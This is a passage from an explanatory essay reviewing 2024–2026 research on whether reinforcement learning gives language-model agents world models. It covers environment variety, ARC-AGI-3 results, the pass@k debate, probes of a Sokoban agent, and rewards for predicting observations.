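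The benefit of broad training was also clearer inside the six domains than outside them. The 7B Guru model scored 39.4 on a logic puzzle where three models with narrower training scored 1 or less. On two benchmarks outside the six domains, it scored 35.8 and 18.6, slightly below the 39.6 and 19.8 of General Reasoner, a model trained mainly on science and mathematics.

### Variety with the amount of training held fixed

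*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of variety. It introduces 400 programs that each generate unlimited problems of one kind, such as sorting a list by hand or solving a Sudoku. Each program raises the difficulty once the model correctly answers at least 90% of the program's hardest current problems. The researchers trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of these programs under identical setups, then tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 other programs. Training on more programs raised all four models' accuracy on these test problems.

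A single program never runs out of problems, so a shortage of data can't explain the result. This is good evidence that variety itself helps. In a separate comparison, training on all 400 programs raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing the model's original training raised it by only 0.49 points, despite using over three times the computing time. The two training runs differed in more than variety, because the original training did not adjust its difficulty to the model.

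Zeng and colleagues define an environment as a program with a prompt template, a problem generator and a checker. These environments have no states for the model to move between. The best-controlled evidence that variety helps therefore comes from problems the model answers in a single step, where the world-model theorems guarantee nothing of interest.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a similar benefit for Llama 3.1 8B, which did better on mathematics after training on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds than after training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The number of problems can't explain the gain, since the synthetic set was smaller. But the gain might come from the problems being synthetic rather than from the number of kinds.

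### ARC-AGI-3 and learning new rules

Most of these experiments used small models, and stronger models have since made large gains in unfamiliar environments. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, places an agent in small game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. The agent has to act, watch what changes and work out how to win. People can solve every environment. According to the foundation's 2026 paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the best score by a leading model at the benchmark's release in March was 0.50%.

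The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The September figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context.

Such gains are hard to explain as recall of familiar tasks. A model that wins a game with unexplained rules must have learned at least some of those rules from its own attempts. Because it can learn during an episode, its trained weights need not contain a model of any particular game.

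The two September scores differ by 37 points, which shows how much this competence depends on memory. That gap is larger than the 33 points between the July score and the September score on the standard harness. The theorems apply to the complete rule that turns a history into an action, so the relevant agent is the model together with its harness. An auditor who tested the same model in a different harness might recover different predictions or none.

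The 2025 theorem also implies little about an agent with a high score, because each game has essentially one goal, winning. The agent may need a good grasp of the rules that lead to victory, but it can ignore any rule that never affects its chance of winning. To apply the theorem, someone would have to give the agent many other goals in the same game, such as reaching a particular losing position.

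The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% can't be credited to training variety alone either. The models came from different developers and may differ in size, pretraining, amount of reinforcement learning and length of reasoning. Developers may also have trained later models on similar games. Attributing the gain to variety would require giving two versions of one model the same amount of training, one on few environments and the other on many, and testing both on the same harness.

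### The shallow-transfer objection

According to the shallow-transfer objection, reinforcement learning produces skills that work only on the training tasks and close relatives, while the theorems need competence on goals that nobody selected for training. After training, for example, Xi and colleagues' 7B model averaged about 79 out of 100 in the environments where it had trained and 41 in the others. If a perfect agent would score close to 100, these scores correspond to average failure rates of about 0.21 and 0.59. The theorems that allow randomized policies give no useful bound when the average failure rate is 0.59.

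The usual reply is that training has become broader. *Agent-World* has nearly 400 times as many environments as Xi and colleagues used, and the models that score well on ARC-AGI-3 are far more capable than a 7B model from 2024. This answers the general claim that trained competence stays within its task families. Zeng and colleagues found that more varied training improves results on unseen problems when the amount of training is equal, and the experiments with unfamiliar tools mostly support this finding.

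Average performance across new environments can rise while competence at unusual goals within each one stays low, so a higher average gives only limited support to the theorems' premises. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues for more environments because training on more tasks in one fixed environment optimizes performance there, which is not in general the same as optimizing the average over many environments. By the same reasoning, optimizing average reward over many environments with one or two goals each does not optimize success across all the goals in any one of them.

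Breadth gives somewhat more support to the domain-shift theorem, but the tests rarely match its conditions. The *Scalable Environments* paper describes a suitable kind of variation, in which layouts, entities or observations change while the basic way of interacting stays the same. A study could change one mechanism at a time, tell the agent about the change and measure how much reward it loses. Benchmarks with unfamiliar tools change the tools, the data and the request at once. Good results on them show that a model can adapt, but not which causal relations it has learned.

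Shallow transfer is a serious problem for the claim that one trained model must contain accurate models of environments it has never seen, but a much smaller one for the claim that it contains a model of an environment where it trained on many goals. For example, poor transfer from a shop to a household is no evidence against a world model of the shop, since the 2025 theorem concerns only goals in the shop. Within the shop, Xi and colleagues found strong transfer to harder orders.

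Larger studies might narrow the disagreement. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), which studies how reinforcement learning transfers across agent domains, calls for tests with more domains and model sizes and for work connecting the findings to theories of generalization. Adding domains alone would not settle whether the 2025 theorem applies, because it would not test new goals in a trained environment.

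### Many held-out goals in one environment

The missing experiment would train a model on many goals in one environment and test it on many other goals in the same environment. Suppose a sandbox has 20 commands, and its builder sets how often each one fails. The model trains on ordinary jobs that use the commands, such as deploying a program or moving a database. The held-out goals include other ordinary jobs and diagnostic bets on the same commands, such as a bet that a command will succeed more than six times in ten.

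Two comparisons would show where any competence came from: one with the same model before reinforcement learning, and one with a copy trained on the same number of episodes spread over many environments. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) already uses this kind of control for tasks with images, giving every run 7,680 training samples and holding out 30 of 200 environments. The new experiment would hold out goals instead of environments.

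If the trained model bets well, an observer can recover the failure rates from its choices and check them against the true ones. If it does well on new ordinary jobs but bets no better than before training, its competence has transferred to those jobs but not to the goals the theorem requires. Benchmarks that contain only ordinary jobs can't distinguish these outcomes.

Cai and colleagues' environments would be a practical starting point. They have about 108 tasks each, far more than DeepSeek's, and the checker compares the final contents of a database with a target, so almost any contents the tools can produce could serve as a new goal. The builder would have to give the held-out goals the same starting state as the training goals, because each task now starts from its own data. The builder would also have to make some of the tools fail at known rates, because they are now ordinary Python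 functions that update a database.

A fairly small sample of held-out goals can establish a low average failure rate, but no sample can establish a low failure rate on every goal. If the model chooses the better side in all of 300 randomly drawn bets, we can be 95% confident that it chooses the worse side in at most about 1% of such bets. At that average failure rate, with the margin set at 0.25 as before, regret would add only 0.015 to the average error of the probabilities recovered in the theorem from *What Capable Agents Must Know*.

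## Whether reinforcement learning builds a world model or draws on one already there

A model that bets well on held-out goals must encode the probabilities it bets on. But the theorems concern only the finished policy, so the model may have learned those probabilities in pretraining. To show that reinforcement learning built the world model, researchers have to test for one before and after reinforcement learning, and the result may depend on the test they use.

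### Choices, stated predictions and activations

In the theorems, an observer infers a world model from the agent's choices, and so misses anything the agent knows but doesn't act on. Suppose the agent has read that the test passes 70% of the time, but habitually writes "high" whatever the goal. The observer would conclude that the test always passes.

A simpler method is to describe a state and an action and ask the model to predict what happens next. This can reveal knowledge that the agent never uses, since a model may give a test a 70% chance of passing and then bet as though the chance were 90%. It can also miss knowledge that shows only in behaviour, just as a person may catch a ball without being able to say where it would have landed. And a model may answer badly only because the question leaves unclear how much detail the researcher wants.

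Researchers with access to the network can train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally). If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the fact, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test for use by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. Both methods are limited to facts that researchers think to look for. A probe may fail because the network lacks the fact or because it stores the fact in a form the probe can't read.

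### A Sokoban agent with no pretraining

An agent that starts from random weights has no earlier model to draw on, so anything it represents after training must come from that training. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of such an agent. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. It has no separate component for predicting what comes next, and it learned from 250 million moves.

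The researchers trained probes to predict two things about each square of the grid: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe received only the activations for its own square and had 160 parameters, too few for the probe to solve the puzzle itself. The probes still did far better than similar probes given the board instead of the activations. Across the whole grid, their predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate as it kept computing.

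To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then added to the agent's activations a pattern that marked the short route as "never" and pointed towards the start of the long route. Adding this pattern in the network's last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random patterns of similar strength. Early in training, the versions of the agent whose routes the probes could read best also gained most from extra computing time.

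Reinforcement learning alone can therefore produce internal predictions that guide action. These predictions are narrower than a world model in the theorems' sense, because they describe where the boxes will go if the agent carries out its plan, not what would follow from every possible action. The evidence that the agent weighs alternatives consists mainly of examples. In one, the agent starts on an appealing route and then replaces it with a longer one that works.

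This result doesn't follow from the 2025 theorem. Sokoban is deterministic, some of its moves are irreversible, and every level has the same kind of goal. The agent also had millions of moves to learn one set of rules, while DeepSeek's synthesized environments average only a few tasks each. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in a second network design, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

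### New abilities or more frequent ones

A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about files, shops and programs before reinforcement learning starts. Researchers disagree about whether verifiable rewards give it new abilities or make it use those it already has more often. They usually frame the debate in terms of *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds.

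Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a problem and two are correct. Its pass@1 is about 3%, its pass@8 is about 24%, and its pass@64 is 100%. In general, if c of n attempts succeed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) while lowering its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64). Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is above 99%. If training raises the success rate to 80% on five of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, pass@1 rises to 40% and pass@64 falls to 50%.

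Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models solved more problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small. The base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256.

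Lucky guesses could explain the base models' success at large k, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning in the models' answers. Of 25 very hard problems that a base model solved at least once, 24 had at least one answer with valid reasoning. In a test on only two problems, the base model was also about as likely to write the trained model's answers as the answers it most readily wrote itself. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked answers, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k. They conclude that current reinforcement learning draws on reasoning already present in the base model.

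*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) offers an explanation for the losses. Learning to solve some problems can reduce success on others, and training tends to reinforce the problems the base model already solves often.

The usual reply is that the training was too short or the tasks too familiar. The developers of ProRL, a prolonged form of this training, argue that it lets a model solve some problems that the base model can't solve even with extensive sampling, as *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) recounts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a four-billion-parameter model never found a full solution to one family of puzzles in 128 attempts per puzzle, but solved them all after staged reinforcement learning.

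*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes a similar change in mazes, where success depends on foreseeing where each move leads. The base model, which takes images as well as text, solved no maze of five or more steps in up to 512 attempts. Training increased the length of maze it could handle from about two steps to about six.

A model can fail a problem 256 times in a row and still be able to solve it. If it solves the problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 times and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) picked out problems that the base model failed 256 times and found that some became solvable during training. The untrained model might also have solved some of them in a second test. The paper also found that losses on other problems,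 which the model could no longer solve, offset more and more of these gains, so the total number of solvable problems doesn't show how many were gained and lost.

### Tool use and long chains of steps

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) extended the dispute to agents that use a search tool. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 200 questions and gave it 64 attempts at each of 300 new ones. Some questions, such as one asking for the nationality of a film's director, needed two searches in sequence because the first result supplied the query for the second.

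| Questions (100 of each) | Solved before | Solved after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do on tasks that need sequential searches, but the evidence is thin. There were five gains and one loss on sequential questions, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Questions with independent searches show the same split, so the gain doesn't look specific to sequences. Together, the two kinds of question give ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning outperforms imitation. On sequential questions,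 the reinforcement-trained model solved nine that a model fine-tuned on expert searches missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved.

Their explanation also partly supports both sides. The trained model got more correct answers out of the same two rounds, without learning to chain more searches. Zhai and colleagues describe this as a shift of probability towards strategies that the base model already had. The search tool always returned the same paragraphs for the same query, so the agent had no uncertain outcomes to learn about.

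*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) shows how improving existing skills can make new problems solvable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes all 20 about once in 1,250 attempts, so 256 attempts will probably all fail. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, without teaching it any new kind of step, the model solves the problem 12% of the time.

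Surveys have not fully settled the question. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that the result depends on how close the task is to what the base model can already do. In this view, training mostly improves selection among answers the model can already produce on tasks where it succeeds, and may bring out new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (April 2026) still calls the base model's limits "largely unbreached".

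### Why pass@k says little about world models

Pass@k can't detect the knowledge that the theorems are about. Suppose a base model answers the flaky-test bets at random. In ten attempts at any bet, it picks the better side at least once 99.9% of the time, so its pass@10 score leaves almost no room for improvement. But an observer can't learn anything about the test from how often the model picks each side.

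Now suppose a trainer rewards the winning bets, and the model comes to write "high" up to k = 6 and "low" from k = 7. Training has only changed how often the model gives two answers it could always give. Yet the policy now encodes a pass rate of about 0.7, which it didn't before, and that information came from the wins and losses.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right that training only reweights what a base model can already do, reinforcement learning may still build a world model in the theorems' sense. The new bets don't prove that it did, because the base model may already have represented the pass rate without using it to bet. In that case, the reward only connected existing information to a choice. An observer could tell these cases apart by also asking the base model how often the test passes.

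### Rewarding predictions

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains language agents to predict what their actions will do, which they often struggle to anticipate. The researchers first let a model act in an environment and record what follows each action. The model is then given the history and an action, reasons, and writes a prediction of the next observation. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, for example, it might predict which objects it will see when it goes to a countertop. A second model converts the prediction and the real observation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the agent gets a reward of one if the two lists are close enough. For tool replies in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the reward instead depends on how much wording the prediction shares with the real reply.

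This stage gives no reward for completing a task. The researchers compared models with and without this stage, before and after ordinary training for task success. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Reward in training | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Well-formed output only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Correct prediction | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
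| Correct prediction, then task success | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Prediction training improved the models without rewarding them for finishing tasks. In τ²-bench, the share of tool calls with invented tool names or wrong arguments fell from about 25% to 9%. A model rewarded only for well-formed output saw the same data and barely improved, so exposure to the environment and better formatting explain little of the gain.

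Training a model on prediction before training it for task success raised its score by 6.9 points in ALFWorld and 5.7 points in τ²-bench, compared with training for task success alone. With GPT-4.1 as the simulated customer and a longer limit on each conversation, the model scored 45.3% after prediction training alone, 38.0% after task-success training alone, and 46.0% after both. In that setup, adding task-success training to prediction training raised the score by only 0.7 points.

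The gains suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning left useful knowledge unlearned or unused. If reward for task success had already led the models to learn their environments well and use what they learned, separate training in prediction should have added little. Part of the difference could come from the longer total training of the models that went through both stages. But when the researchers replaced the prediction reward with imitation of the recorded observations, and then trained for task success, ALFWorld performance was 80.4%, no better than without the extra stage.

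These results don't contradict the theorems, because a model that fails a fifth of its household tasks doesn't meet a strict limit on failure, and tasks such as moving a knife to a side table need only some of the environment's transitions. The high score from task reward alone also shows that an agent can do well without separate training in prediction.

### Prediction before and after training

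The paper also measured prediction directly. On observations held out from training, accuracy rose from 16.8% to 76.2% in ALFWorld and from 18.9% to 73.8% in τ²-bench. These scores use the same measure as the training reward, so a model could raise them by learning the expected wording. The researchers therefore paid two people to judge predictions without knowing which model had written them. A prediction counted as correct only if it contained everything the agent needed for its task. By this standard, accuracy rose from 11% to 67% in ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% in τ²-bench.

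The low starting figures suggest that pretraining had not given these seven- and eight-billion-parameter models a good model of either environment, or at least not one that prompting could elicit. The higher figures show what rewarding prediction can achieve. To measure the effect of rewarding task success, researchers would have to give the same test to models trained for task success alone.

The closest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues' work on transfer. They found that training models to write programs that pass tests did little to improve the models' ability to predict a given program's output. This is evidence against the idea that models automatically learn to state predictions when they learn to succeed at tasks. It doesn't show whether the models' choices had come to reflect the consequences of actions.

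Accurate prediction of this kind also falls short of a world model in the theorems' sense, which consists of probabilities. A model that always predicts a pass for the flaky test is right 70% of the time, while one that predicts passes and failures in their true proportions is right only 58% of the time. A reward for matching the real result therefore favours the first model, and would still favour it if the test passed 60% or 95% of the time. In τ²-bench, the researchers also replaced the values in database replies with descriptions of their type, to stop the model from memorizing customers' details. As a result, the model learned what kind of reply each tool gives but not what the database contains.

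A trainer could fix the first problem by asking the model for a probability and scoring it. For instance, the trainer could count a pass as one and a failure as zero, then subtract from the reward the squared difference between that result and the stated probability. If the chance of a pass were 0.7, the model would earn the highest average reward by stating 0.7.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

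A model can also succeed at its usual tasks while its answers imply an impossible world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks similar to language models on directions from New York taxi rides. The networks almost always proposed legal turns and could find routes between new pairs of places. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' directions, it included nonexistent streets, some with physically impossible orientations. The networks also performed much worse when forced to take detours.

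Their tests check whether a network accepts the same onward directions after two routes that end at the same corner with the same destination ahead. A network that accepts a turn after one route and rejects it after the other doesn't treat the corner as a single place, even if it gives good directions on the usual routes.

These networks don't meet the theorems' competence condition. The 2025 theorem's goals include sequences such as "go to this corner, turn left, and eventually reach the station", which force the agent off its usual route. A network that gets lost after the turn fails a goal that a perfect agent would achieve. High success on ordinary trips limits the average failure rate only for similar trips. The networks also learned by predicting text, not from reward, so the result is a reason for caution about judging any model by its usual tasks but isn't a finding about reinforcement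 learning.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tested a network that predicted the orbits of planets accurately. When the network was fine-tuned to predict the forces between the bodies, the forces it predicted implied a law of gravitation that made no physical sense. The theorems' definition of a world model requires it to give the right next state, which the network could do without representing the forces, so this result would not count as a failure under that definition. The earlier theorem about domain shifts shows that agents that must adapt to changed causes would need more than correct next-state predictions.

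### The recovery procedure on language models

Richens and colleagues tried their recovery procedure on small agents in the 20-state environment. Khetarpal and colleagues used a language model, but asked it to predict next states. No published study appears to have recovered transition probabilities from a language model's choices between diagnostic goals.

Trying it would take little compute. Ten runs of a flaky command give ten bets, so sampling 50 answers to each bet takes 500 short replies per command. As in the proposed test with held-out goals, the experimenter would set each command's failure rate and could check the result against that rate.

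To separate the effect of reward from that of pretraining, the experimenter could write new commands and draw their failure rates at random, so that the model couldn't have learned them in pretraining. Before and after reinforcement learning, the model would bet on each command and state the command's failure rate, with no earlier runs in its context. If both the bets and the stated rates start out wrong and become accurate, training on reward built that part of the world model. If only the bets become accurate, the model learned the rates from reward but can't report them.

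The result would probably be different for familiar tools. Pretraining text describes at length what common commands do and how they fail, so a model might state the likely outcome correctly before it receives any reward. If its bets then improved while its stated predictions stayed the same, reinforcement learning would have taught it to act on a world model it already had.
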